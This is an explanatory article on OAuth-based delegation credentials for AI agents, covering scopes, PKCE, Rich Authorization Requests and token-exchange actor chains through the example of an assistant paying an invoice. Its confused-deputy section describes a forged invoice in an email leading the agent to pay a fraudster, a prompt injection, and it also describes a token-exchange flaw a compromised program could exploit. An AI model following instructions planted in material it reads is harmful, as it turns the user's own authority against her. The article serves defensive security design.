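# Cryptographic delegation credentials and scoped tokens for AI agents

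## What problem do delegation credentials for AI agents address?

A delegation credential is data that a program presents to an online service to show that a particular person has allowed it to do particular things. Such credentials existed before AI agents. For example, a calendar app that reads someone's mail account usually does so with a token that the mail provider issued after the account's owner clicked "allow". AI agents are a new use for these credentials. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses the steps towards a goal and carries them out on outside services, such as reading mail, editing files and paying bills. When a request arrives, the service's operator needs to know whether a person or a program sent it, whom the program acts for, and what that person agreed to.

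Suppose Ana asks her assistant, an AI agent, to pay Birch Ltd $240 for invoice 4471. The invoice is in her email, so the assistant asks a second agent, which can open her mailbox, to send back the details. The assistant then tells her bank to transfer the money.

### Paying with Ana's own password

The quickest way for Ana to let the assistant pay Birch Ltd is to give the assistant her banking password. She could also create an API key, a long random string that lets a program call a service without anyone logging in, and paste it into the assistant's settings. Either method gets Birch Ltd paid but causes problems afterwards.

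The bank's log now records only that Ana paid $240. If the money went to the wrong account, the bank cannot tell from this entry whether Ana mistyped a digit or the assistant misread the invoice, and Ana cannot prove that she did not order the payment herself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (the body behind the OpenID Connect log-in standard), reports that services often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own. Lawyers then have little evidence for deciding who bears the loss. The payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said at an industry conference that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*).

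The password also gives access to Ana's statements, savings account and list of payees, none of which the errand requires. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly criticizes API keys for giving broad access with no finer limits. Some services do let customers restrict a key, but this is an extra step that people in a hurry skip.

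The payment takes a minute, but the password keeps working until Ana changes it, and a key may keep working until someone remembers to delete it. Meanwhile, copies accumulate. NIST mentions configuration files, notes and logs, where keys are often stored unencrypted and within reach of many people. If the assistant brings in another program to help with the payment, it also has to give that program all of Ana's access or none.

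One fix is to have the assistant ask Ana before every step, which would work for a single invoice but scales badly. In South's example, one instruction from an analyst to an agent that manages an advertising budget can lead to hundreds of calls within seconds, to pause campaigns, adjust bids and move funds. People who get many prompts start to approve them without reading them, which South and NIST both call consent fatigue. NIST compares it to a known attack in which a thief who already has someone's password triggers log-in notifications until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop.

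### Impersonation and delegation

Authentication checks an identity, such as whether a user is really Ana. Authorization determines what an identified party may do, such as whether Ana may move money out of an account. A principal is a person, organisation or program that a service can authenticate and that can hold permissions. Ana is a principal, but whether the assistant should be one too is a design choice. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, counts agents and services as principals alongside users.

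When the assistant logs in with Ana's password, it impersonates her. Impersonation means that an agent uses a principal's credential, so the service can identify only the principal. The term does not imply bad faith, and Ana may have shared her password willingly. Under delegation, an agent acts for a principal under its own identity, and the service can identify both. The bank's log would then record that the assistant, acting for Ana, paid $240 to Birch Ltd.

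Impersonation can happen without anyone sharing a password. An agent that runs on Ana's laptop under her user account inherits her files and permissions, and NIST lists this as a popular and risky way to deploy agents. Agents that operate a web browser, such as OpenAI's Operator, click through the bank's pages much as Ana would. According to South, a service can hardly tell such clicks from the user's, and any limits the service's engineers built into its programming interface don't apply.

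Impersonation has the advantage of already working with every service that has a log-in page, without the service changing anything. Fisher and Galluzzo, who wrote the NIST post, accept that consumers will keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also the easy one. Delegation also raises a privacy problem, because a record that ties each action to a named agent and a named user is just as useful for tracking that user across services as it is for audits. South considers this tension unresolved because cryptographic methods that let an agent prove a single fact while revealing little else are still hard to fit into existing identity standards.

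### Four questions for a credential

South reduces the service's problem to whether a given agent may take a given action for a given party at a given moment. This question can be divided into four smaller ones.

| Question | What the bank learns from Ana's password | What it could learn from a delegation credential |
|---|---|---|
| Who is acting? | Ana, supposedly | The assistant |
| For whom? | Ana | Ana |
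| What may it do? | Anything Ana may do | Pay $240 to Birch Ltd for invoice 4471 |
| Until when? | Until Ana changes the password | Ten minutes from now |

The agent's permissions are the hardest of these to write down. Older software got its instructions from button clicks and form fields, and South points out that a click is a clear act of consent that a service can record. An agent gets a sentence, a forwarded email thread or a photograph of a bill, and has to work out what its user meant to permit. Zhou and Zhang also name a basic challenge of the field: the plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority, so the grant has to leave room for finding things out and still limit what the agent can then do. If Ana had said only "pay the Birch invoice", neither she nor the assistant would have known the amount until the second agent had read her mail.

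Permission for one step also doesn't imply permission for the next. Zhou and Zhang describe a grant as passing part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions, with a separate decision needed at each boundary the work crosses. Ana's second agent may open the invoice, but that permission alone doesn't allow it to forward the invoice to an outside service, let alone pay it.

### Signatures, hashes and signed tokens

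A credential that reads "Ana allows this" doesn't prove that Ana gave permission if the assistant could have written it. The bank needs to know who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Most proposals for agents use two standard cryptographic tools to establish both.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is one word or a whole film. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash can therefore stand in for a document. If a credential contains the hash of invoice 4471, anyone who holds the invoice can recompute the hash and compare. Hashing hides the input only if the input is hard to guess. Someone who suspects that a hashed amount is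 $240 can hash "240" and look for a match.

A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key *sk* secret and publishes the public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the signer typically hashes it and computes a signature from the hash and the private key:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*))

Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*), which returns true only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly this message. Changing one digit of the amount makes the check fail. Some systems instead use one shared secret key to both create and check a message authentication code. This is faster than using a signature, but anyone who can check a code can also forge one.

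The usual container for a signed credential is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet protocols, published as a standard in 2015. JSON is a plain text format for pairs of names and values. A JWT in its common signed form has three parts: a header that names the signing method, a payload with the statements (known as claims), and a signature over both. A payload for Ana's errand might look like this:

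```
{
  "iss": "anas-bank-login",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "anas-bank-payments",
  "scope": "payments",
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796119800
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the bank's authorization server, which obtains Ana's consent and issues tokens. The subject (`sub`) is Ana. The audience (`aud`) is the one service that should accept the token, here the bank's payment system. `scope` holds a named permission. The last two numbers are the times of issue and expiry, ten minutes apart, in seconds since the start of 1970. When the assistant presents the token, the payment system looks up the issuer's public key, verifies the signature, and checks that it is the intended audience and that the token has not expired. Only then does it check whether the permission covers the request. It can do all this without contacting the authorization server.

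This token specifies whom the assistant is acting for and when the token expires, and it describes what the assistant may do in one word. It doesn't identify the assistant. South mentions a further claim, `act`, which an issuer can use to name the acting party.

A signature shows who made a statement, but not whether the statement was wise. It also doesn't keep the statement secret. The payload of an ordinary signed JWT is encoded for transport, and anyone who gets the token can read it. Unless the service requires further proof from the sender, anyone with a copy of the token can also use it, which is why engineers call it a bearer token.

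### The confused deputy

Now suppose the bank has done everything properly. The assistant has its own identity, and its token is genuine, fresh and meant for this bank. But the email the second agent opens comes from a fraudster. It looks like invoice 4471, but says that Birch Ltd has changed banks and gives a new account number. The assistant orders the transfer to that account. Every check at the bank succeeds, because the assistant does act for Ana and is allowed to make payments.

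Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The program holds authority on someone else's behalf, and a third party who lacks that authority gets the program to misuse it. Norm Hardy coined the name in 1988 for an incident with a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write to the folder that held a company's billing records. A user without that permission told it to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

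In Ana's case, the fraudster never has access to the password or the token. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on security guidance for companies that deploy agents, describes a related danger in which a compromised agent with excessive permissions approves payments or changes contracts, with nothing unusual appearing in the audit log.

Language models are easily confused deputies because they receive the user's request and outside material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, someone places text in a web page, file or tool result, and a model that reads the text mistakenly follows it as an instruction.

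The assistant cannot protect itself by ignoring the mail, either, since it has to get the account number from somewhere. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from a source that may grant authority. An invoice can supply an account number, but it cannot expand what Ana allowed. Whether a credential helps enforce this distinction depends on how specific it is. A token that allows "payments" lets the fraudster's transfer through, while one that allows payments only to Birch Ltd's known account would have led the bank to reject the transfer, even if the email had completely misled the assistant.

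### The gap as standards bodies see it

The OpenID Foundation's white paper is not a standard, and its case rests on practitioners' judgment and example scenarios. South and his co-authors think existing tools already handle simple cases well. If an employee's agent uses several of one company's internal tools while the employee waits, OAuth, the common framework for issuing limited access tokens, is enough, because one authority can identify every user, agent and service involved. They think OAuth is inadequate when the work crosses between organisations, when the agent runs for days after the instruction, or when it serves several people at once. For instance, a finance chief's agent that answers questions in a group chat may reveal salaries that only the finance chief is allowed to see. Ana's errand crosses between organisations, since her assistant, mail provider and bank have no log-in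 system in common. In a March 2026 reply to a NIST request for information, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the gap as one between what users and agents expect and what engineers have implemented.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments by April. Their questions include how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to set the least necessary privilege for a program whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how a log can tie an agent's action to a human authorization in a way that no one can later dispute. The draft covered only agents inside companies and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later work, which would have excluded someone like Ana. The centre received around 650 responses,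 according to Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, who spoke at the conference that Biometric Update covered. It has since decided to look at consumer uses too.

The August post drew on those comments, and its tone is closer to exasperation. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that most of the problems with agents' credentials are ones security staff have fought for decades: shared passwords, keys that never expire, and far more access than needed. They give no figures on how common these habits are among agent users. They are fairly optimistic about remedies, and write that tokens with tight permissions and a fixed audience already exist. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting such tokens in September. They consider consumer services the harder case, because a bank has little control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer.

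In October 2026 the same group published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. What an agent may do should stay separate from what it decides to try. By this account, no single principle stops a confused deputy; stopping one requires a combination of delegation, least privilege and access rules that do not depend on the model's judgment. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet all ten principles, and it plans to use them to guide demonstrations in company and consumer settings.

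## How does an OAuth token limit what an agent may do?

OAuth lets an outside program use an online service without the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), an IETF standard, defines the current version. It addresses the problems with shared passwords described earlier, and also the problem that Ana can shut out one program only by changing her password, which shuts out every other program that uses it. Under OAuth, each program instead gets an access token, a short-lived credential that it presents to the service with each request.

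### The four roles

Hardt defines four roles. The resource owner is whoever can grant access, here Ana. The client is the program that requests access, so the term refers here to the assistant and not to the bank's customer. The authorization server logs Ana in, obtains her consent and issues the token. The resource server holds the data or performs the action, and here it is the bank's payment system. One authorization server can issue tokens for several resource servers, such as one for payments and another for statements.

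Ana's mail provider is a different company from her bank and has its own authorization server. The agent that reads her mail therefore needs a separate grant from the mail provider, because a token from the bank does not work there.

The assistant's developer normally registers it with the bank beforehand. The bank gives the assistant a client identifier and records a redirect address, where the bank will send Ana's browser after she consents. An assistant that runs on its developer's servers can also authenticate itself with a secret or private key kept there, which makes it a confidential client in OAuth terms. An assistant that runs as an app on Ana's phone is a public client, because anyone who takes the app apart can read a secret stored in it.

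### The authorization-code flow

Suppose the assistant now has the details of invoice 4471 and needs permission to pay it. The flow that Hardt calls the authorization code grant, with the later PKCE check added, works like this:

1. The assistant opens Ana's browser at the bank's authorization server. The link contains the client identifier, the scope it wants (`payments`), the redirect address, a random value called `state`, and a hash that the bank will need in step 4. The bank compares the redirect address with the registered one, so that a fraudster cannot edit the link and have the reply sent to his own site.

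2. Ana logs in on the bank's page, and the bank asks her whether the assistant may make payments. The assistant never sees her password. If she refuses, it gets an error message and no token.

3. The bank sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code and the same `state` value. The code is good for one use and should expire within ten minutes. If someone presents it a second time, the bank must refuse and should revoke any tokens it issued for the first use. The assistant checks that `state` matches the value it sent. Without this check, a fraudster could start a request for his own account and trick Ana's browser into delivering the resulting code, and the assistant would then work in the fraudster's account while Ana believed it was hers.

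4. The assistant sends the code directly to the authorization server, together with the secret from which it computed the hash in step 1. A confidential client also authenticates itself. The bank checks that it issued this code to this client, that the redirect address hasn't changed, and that the secret produces the hash.

5. The bank returns an access token and usually says how many seconds it will last. The token doesn't pass through the browser, where it could end up in the history or in a log of visited addresses.

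6. The assistant orders the transfer and attaches the token. The payment system checks the token and the permission before it moves any money.

The 2012 standard also included shortcuts for getting a token. In the implicit grant, the authorization server skipped the code and put the access token in the redirect address. In the password grant, the user typed a password into the client, which exchanged it for a token. In *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, the IETF's 2025 security guidance, Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues advise against the implicit grant in most cases because tokens can leak from the address. They ban the password grant outright. Even if the client is honest, they argue, the password can leak from more places, and users learn to type it into pages other than the bank's.

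### What the PKCE check prevents

The secret and hash in the flow above come from Proof Key for Code Exchange, or PKCE (pronounced "pixy"), which became an IETF standard in 2015. Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal designed it to stop an attack that they say had already occurred in practice (*Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients*, 2015). A phone app can ask the operating system to send it all links of a certain kind, and some systems let two apps claim the same kind. A malicious app on Ana's phone could claim the assistant's links, intercept the authorization code in step 3 and exchange it for a token. The client identifier wouldn't prevent this, because every copy of the assistant's app has the same one.

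With PKCE, the assistant creates a new random string *v*, the code verifier, for each request. The recommended method is to generate 32 random bytes and write them as 43 characters. The assistant then computes the code challenge *c*:

*c* = Base64url(SHA-256(*v*))

Base64url encodes bytes as characters that are safe in a web address. The assistant sends *c* in step 1, and the bank stores it with the code. In step 4 the assistant sends *v*, and the bank repeats the calculation and compares the result with *c*. A thief who has the code, and even *c*, can't produce *v*, because 32 random bytes allow 2^256 possibilities, too many to guess.

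PKCE only shows that the program that finishes the request also started it. The malicious app could pass this check by starting its own request with the assistant's client identifier and its own verifier. The main safeguard would then be the bank's consent page, which would show the assistant's name.

The security guidance by Lodderstedt and colleagues now requires PKCE for public clients and recommends it for confidential ones. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) is due to make these rules part of the core specification. It is still an adopted draft. It reached its sixteenth revision in September 2026, and the working group plans to submit it for final approval in December.

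### Scope, audience, expiry and subject

A token can carry several scopes, separated by spaces. Each one adds access, so `payments statements` allows both. The bank may grant less than the assistant requested, but it must then tell the assistant what it granted. If the assistant doesn't request a scope, the bank must apply a default or refuse the request.

Scopes usually specify a kind of access but not where it applies. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, lists examples from real services, such as `email`, `user_photos` and `channels:read`. The extension it defines, an IETF standard since 2020, lets the client name the service at which it will use the token. The authorization server should then restrict the token's audience to that service. If an outside company runs the bank's statement service and the assistant sends it a token that also works for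 payments, a dishonest employee there could copy the token and order a transfer. If the token's audience is the statement service alone, the payment system rejects it. A token can have several audiences, but the standard discourages this because each service that receives the token could use it at the others.

OAuth does not prescribe what a token looks like. It can be a random string that the payment system looks up at the authorization server, or a signed JWT that the payment system can check by itself. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, standardised the signed version in 2021. In that format, the header and payload of the assistant's token could look like this, with short names in place of full web addresses:

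```
{ "typ": "at+jwt", "alg": "RS256", "kid": "bank-key-7" }

{
  "iss": "anas-bank-login",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "anas-bank-payments",
  "client_id": "assistant-app",
  "scope": "payments",
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796119800,
  "jti": "c71e09"
}
```

The header gives the type of token, the signing method and the key that the bank used. The payload has two claims that the earlier example lacked: `jti`, a serial number, and `client_id`, which identifies the program that obtained the token. The payment system makes these checks before it acts:

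| Part of the token | The bank's check | What the check stops |
|---|---|---|
| `typ` | This is an access token | Use of a log-in token, which only confirms who Ana is |
| Signature and `alg` | The signature matches a key of the authorization server, and `alg` isn't `none` | Forged, altered or unsigned tokens |
| `iss` | The issuer is the bank's authorization server | Tokens from another issuer |
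| `aud` | The payment system is an intended audience | Tokens meant for another service |
| `exp` | The token hasn't expired | Use of an old token |
| `scope` | The permission covers a transfer | Use of, say, a statements-only token to pay |

A resource server may accept a token for a few minutes after it expires, in case the server's clock is wrong, which is a long time relative to a ten-minute lifetime. Bertocci specifies every check in the table except the last, whose details he leaves to the service. The bank decides whether `payments` covers the transfer, and may also consider other information, such as whether the payee is new. The token alone would let the assistant send $2,400 instead of $240, and send it to any account.

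The token also contains little information about the agent. Its `client_id` identifies a registered product, and if that product is a phone app, a thousand customers may have copies with the same `client_id`. The bank can use the subject to distinguish Ana's token from another customer's, but it can't tell whether she is using the assistant on her phone or her tablet.

The assistant shouldn't read its own token to find out what it may do. Bertocci forbids clients to do so because the bank may change the token's format at any time. Instead, the assistant has to rely on the information the authorization server sent when issuing the token.

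### Refresh tokens

A ten-minute access token is enough to pay one invoice, but Ana may want the assistant to pay a bill every month while she is asleep. The authorization server can issue a refresh token along with the access token. When the access token expires, the assistant sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token, so Ana doesn't have to log in again. The refresh token never goes to the payment system, and it works only for the client it was issued to.

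A short expiry time on the access token limits how long a copied token is useful, but the agent can keep working for as long as the refresh token lasts. Hardt describes refresh tokens as typically long-lasting. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* page lists an adopted draft on the expiration of refresh tokens and authorizations, last revised in May 2026. The bank doesn't have to issue a refresh token, and it has no reason to for a single payment to Birch Ltd.

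The assistant can use a refresh token to get an access token with some or all of the permissions Ana approved, but never more. If she approved both payments and statements, it can request a token for statements alone when it only needs to look up a balance. This is good practice, but it doesn't reduce what the refresh token can obtain, as Campbell and colleagues point out for audiences. A program that steals the refresh token and can pass as the assistant can still request everything Ana approved.

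To protect the refresh tokens of public clients, Lodderstedt and colleagues require either replacing the token each time the client uses it or making it sender-constrained. A sender-constrained token works only with proof that the sender holds a particular private key.

### When an agent acts on its own account

Some agents don't act for a particular user. For example, a firm's bookkeeping agent might download the firm's bank statements every night. OAuth has a shorter flow for such programs, called the client credentials grant. The agent authenticates itself to the authorization server and gets an access token, with no browser, consent page or authorization code. Only confidential clients may use this flow, because the agent's secret or key is the only thing that prevents a stranger from getting a token. The authorization server shouldn't issue a refresh token, because the agent can authenticate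 again.

The token's subject is now the agent. This is correct for the firm's bookkeeping but a problem if a developer uses the same flow for Ana. Hardt allows the client credentials grant for other people's data if the authorization server has arranged this in advance. The bank could agree with the assistant's developer that the assistant may pay bills for any customer who has signed up, and the assistant would state in each transfer order whose money to use. Nothing in the token would show that Ana had agreed. If an error or a malicious instruction made the assistant name the wrong customer, the token would still be valid for that customer's account.

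Some authorization servers put the client identifier into the subject field when no user is involved. Bertocci also warns that if clients can choose their own identifiers, an attacker could register a program under a privileged user's identifier, and a carelessly written resource server would treat the program as that user. Authorization servers should prevent clients from choosing their own identifiers.

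### Rich Authorization Requests

A bank could define a scope for payments under $300, but it can't define one in advance for every combination of payee, amount and invoice. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, gives the example of a 45-euro transfer to a particular merchant, which scopes are too coarse to express. In this extension, an IETF standard since 2023, the client sends a parameter called `authorization_details`, a list of JSON objects that describe the access it requests.

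Each object must have a `type`, which determines what other fields it may contain. The standard offers five optional fields for general use: `locations` for the services involved, `actions` for what the client may do there, `datatypes` for kinds of data, `identifier` for a particular item such as an account, and `privileges` for a level of access such as administrator. Everything else depends on the type. Adapted from the standard's payment example, Ana's errand would look like this:

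```
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "locations": ["anas-bank-payments"],
    "instructedAmount": {
      "currency": "USD",
      "amount": "240.00"
    },
    "creditorName": "Birch Ltd",
    "creditorAccount": { "number": "55501234" },
    "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 4471"
  }
]
```

The assistant sends this object in step 1 of the flow, instead of the `payments` scope. If Ana approves it, the authorization server passes the approved details to the payment system, usually inside the token. The payment system can then refuse a transfer of $241, or one to a different account.

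The object doesn't limit the assistant to one payment. Unless the bank's rules for `payment_initiation` limit each approval to one transfer, the assistant could order the same $240 transfer twice before the token expires. An object that lists the actions `read` and `write` and the data types `contacts` and `photos` requests both actions on both kinds of data, so a client that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two objects.

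The assistant takes the account number in the object from the invoice. If the invoice is the forged one, the assistant will request permission to pay the fraudster's account. The bank will then enforce exactly what Ana approves, so the attack succeeds unless she notices the new account number on the consent page or the bank compares it with earlier payments.

When the authorization server asks for consent, it must show the user everything the assistant requests, including any ordinary scopes. Ana might see a page that says "Pay $240.00 to Birch Ltd, account 55501234, for invoice 4471". The standard doesn't prescribe the wording or layout, so each service has to design its own page for each type. The service may also let the user fill in details. For instance, Ana could choose which of her accounts to pay from, and the bank would add her choice to the approved permission.

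The details on the page can be sensitive. Someone who gets hold of an encrypted request could open it on their own device and read its contents on the bank's page. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest that a service might show only part of the data to prevent this, though Ana would then have less to check. They also warn that the request normally travels through the user's browser, where someone could alter it. A client can prevent this by signing the request or sending it directly to the authorization server.

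It is unclear how many services accept such requests. The standard's main examples come from open banking, where banks let outside programs start payments and read account data. Adopting it takes more work than adding a scope, because the service has to define each type, build a consent page for it and program its resource servers to enforce the fields. A client can look up the names of the types that a service supports, but the standard doesn't provide a way to look up their fields. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), an individual draft by an author at Raiffeisen Bank International, says that clients depend on separate agreements to learn the fields, and proposes a machine-readable description of them. The lack of a standard lookup is a bigger obstacle for a general-purpose agent than for an app whose developer connects it to one bank and can read that bank's manual.

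### Who decides what a scope means

OAuth leaves the meaning of a scope to the authorization server. The bank decides in advance which scopes exist and what each one allows. If it offers only `statements` and `payments`, Ana must approve or refuse `payments` as a whole and can't grant permission to pay only Birch Ltd, even if she tells her assistant that this is what she wants.

The same word can also mean different things at different services. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe an interface where permission to write includes permission to read, and note that another service may have different rules. So there is no general method for deciding whether one set of authorization details allows less than another. An agent has to learn the rules of each service it uses, and a person who approves its requests would have to know them too.

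Rich Authorization Requests let the assistant fill in values such as the amount and the payee, but the bank decides which fields are available. Suppose Ana wants the assistant to pay only if Birch Ltd has delivered the goods. The assistant could add a field called `onlyIfDelivered`, but if the bank hasn't defined that field for payments, the standard requires the bank's authorization server to reject the whole request.

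## How does a token show that an agent acts for a person?

The access tokens described so far identify Ana as the subject and, through `client_id`, the product that obtained the token. A service has to infer from the product that an agent is acting. This stops working when Ana's assistant passes part of the job to the agent that reads her mail. If the mail agent uses the assistant's token, the mail provider mistakes it for the assistant. If it gets its own token, the record no longer shows that the assistant was involved.

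The IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines a way to get a token that can identify both a person and the program acting for her. The program gives an authorization server one or two tokens it already has and gets the new one back. The standard is meant mainly for web services that call other services on a user's behalf.

### How token exchange works

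Suppose Ana's mail provider knows both the assistant and the mail agent. The assistant needs a token that it can show to the mail agent, and gets it like this:

1. The assistant obtains a subject token, which represents the person it wants to act for. Here, the mail provider issued it after Ana logged in. The token may contain a `may_act` claim, which names a program that is allowed to act for her.

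2. The assistant also obtains an actor token, which represents the party that will do the acting. The subject of this token is the assistant itself.

3. The assistant sends both tokens to the mail provider's authorization server, with the scope it wants and the service where it will use the new token. It should also authenticate itself. If the server didn't require this, a thief with a stolen subject token could exchange it for further tokens.

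4. The server validates both tokens and decides whether the assistant may act for Ana. It can consult the `may_act` claim or apply rules of its own.

5. The server returns the new token and usually its lifetime in seconds.

The payload of Ana's subject token could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "anas-mail-login",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "anas-mail-login",
  "scope": "read_mail",
  "exp": 1796119800,
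  "may_act": { "sub": "assistant" }
}
```

And this is the token that the assistant gets in return:

```
{
  "iss": "anas-mail-login",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "mail-agent",
  "scope": "read_mail",
  "exp": 1796119800,
  "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
}
```

The subject is still Ana. The `may_act` claim gave the assistant permission in advance, and the `act` claim records that the assistant is now acting for her.

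The actor token is optional. If the assistant leaves it out, the new token identifies only Ana, and the result is impersonation. Jones and colleagues allow this deliberately and note that a server can still limit such a token's scope and lifetime. Even when the assistant sends both tokens, the server decides whether the new one identifies both Ana and the assistant.

### The token for Ana, her assistant and the mail agent

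The assistant now presents its token to the mail agent and asks for the details of invoice 4471. The mail agent can't use this token to open the mailbox, because the token's audience is the mail agent. It therefore makes an exchange of its own, with the assistant's token as the subject token and a token that identifies the mail agent as the actor token. The authorization server returns this:

```
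{
  "iss": "anas-mail-login",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "anas-mailbox",
  "scope": "read_mail",
  "exp": 1796119800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, and each earlier actor is nested one level further in. The mailbox server can therefore log that the assistant called the mail agent, which then read the invoice for Ana. If the mail agent called a third program to convert the invoice from a photograph to text, that program's name would go in the outer claim and the other two names would each move one level in.

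### Only the current actor counts

The standard requires a service to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors, which are listed in nested claims, are "informational only".

If the mail provider learns that criminals have taken over the assistant, this rule still bars its mailbox server from refusing the mail agent's request because the assistant appears in the inner claim. The provider has to act earlier, by telling its authorization server to refuse the exchange. The standard doesn't give a reason for the rule, but the mailbox server would have little basis for relying on the inner claim. The authorization server signs the whole token, while Ana and the assistant sign nothing. The chain is therefore the authorization server's record of who took part, and if that server got it wrong, nothing in the token would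 reveal the mistake.

The chain also doesn't limit what each agent may do. Jones and colleagues restrict the `act` claim to information that identifies the actor, which excludes expiry times and audiences. A token therefore can't record that the assistant had permission until noon and the mail agent only until ten past eleven. The whole token has one scope. An authorization server may issue a narrower scope at each exchange, but the standard doesn't require this. In the standard's delegation example, the new token has the same scopes as the old one and expires 59 minutes after it. If the mail agent asks for permission to delete mail as well as read it, only the server's policy can keep it from getting that permission.

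The record can be false. Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, describes a flaw reported to the OAuth working group's mailing list in February 2026. Suppose a compromised program takes part in two jobs, and has a subject token for Ana from one and an actor token for someone else's bookkeeping agent from the other. If it submits the two together, each passes validation because each is genuine, and the standard doesn't require the server to check that they come from the same job. The server then issues a correctly signed token that shows the bookkeeping agent acting for Ana, although it never did. A `may_act` claim could prevent this by naming the only agent allowed to act for her, but issuers don't have to include one.

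### Asking the user about a particular agent

Token exchange starts with a subject token and does not specify how the program got it. It has no step in which Ana sees the name of an agent and agrees to let it act for her. Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed adding this step to the authorization-code flow. They distinguish the client, such as the app on Ana's phone, from the agent that does the work, which may run on the developer's servers.

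When the app sends Ana's browser to the authorization server, it includes the agent's identifier in the `requested_actor` parameter. The consent page should then show the app's name, the agent's name and the requested scopes. If Ana agrees, the server ties the authorization code to all three parties. To get an access token, the app has to send the code with the agent's `actor_token`. The server compares the identity in this token with the one Ana approved and refuses if they differ, so the app can't obtain her consent for one agent and use it for another. The access token has separate claims for Ana, the app and the agent.

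The draft's summary describes user consent as explicit, but its detailed rules say that the server "may" show a consent page, which in IETF usage makes the page optional. Sweeney also notes that the check covers only the first agent. Ana would therefore approve the assistant without learning about the mail agent. The two authors, both at the software company WSO2, last revised the draft in August 2025, and the IETF lists it as expired since February 2026.

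### Naming agents in the same way everywhere

Two companies could each run an agent called `mail-agent`. The short name is enough inside one company, but a service that accepts tokens from both can't tell the two agents apart. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes common rules for the `act` claim. This version is an individual draft dated 30 April 2026 and expires on 1 November.

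Under these rules, each `act` claim must include an `iss` value that shows whose naming system the agent's name belongs to. It should also include a `sub_profile` that gives the type of actor, such as `service` or `ai_agent`. If the assistant's developer named the assistant and the mail provider named the mail agent, the nested part of Ana's token would become:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "mail-agent",
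  "iss": "anas-mail-login",
  "sub_profile": "ai_agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "assistant",
    "iss": "assistant-developer",
    "sub_profile": "ai_agent"
  }
}
```

A mail provider could use the type to let ordinary calendar software read a whole mailbox but restrict AI agents to certain folders. If the type is missing, the service should apply its stricter rules.

McGuinness also argues against inferring the actor from `client_id`, as many services do today. One registered client may run several agents, and a request may pass through other programs. An authorization server mustn't add an `act` claim just because the client's name differs from the user's. It needs evidence of delegation, such as a valid actor token or a record of consent.

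Each server must set a maximum chain length and reject longer chains, because cutting off the oldest names would hide who started the work. Ana's chain has two actors, and McGuinness recommends that servers that handle requests from other organisations accept at least four.

Under McGuinness's profile, organisations decide for themselves, or by agreement with each other, whether a particular agent may act for a particular person. McGuinness recommends, but doesn't require, that services check the combination of user and current actor for sensitive requests. He also lets an authorization server consider earlier actors when deciding whether to issue a new token, which is slightly more permissive than the 2020 standard.

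In another individual draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard lacks common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and checking a chain. They define six variants. In some, every service sees the full list of actors, and in others only part of it. This matters for privacy because a full chain would reveal to Ana's mail provider which assistant she uses.

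### A signed receipt for each step

Even with better names, the mailbox server has to trust that whoever issued the latest token copied the earlier names correctly. McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance*, a companion to the Actor Profile, reduces this dependence. He published a working copy in April 2026 and describes it as experimental.

Whenever an authorization server adds an actor to the chain, it also signs a receipt. The receipt identifies the user, the new actor and the server that added it. The token carries all the receipts in a list, newest first, and each one except the oldest contains a hash of the next older one:

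*prh* = Base64url(SHA-256(*r*))

Here *r* is the complete text of the older receipt, and *prh* stands for "previous receipt hash". The hash exposes any change to the older receipt.

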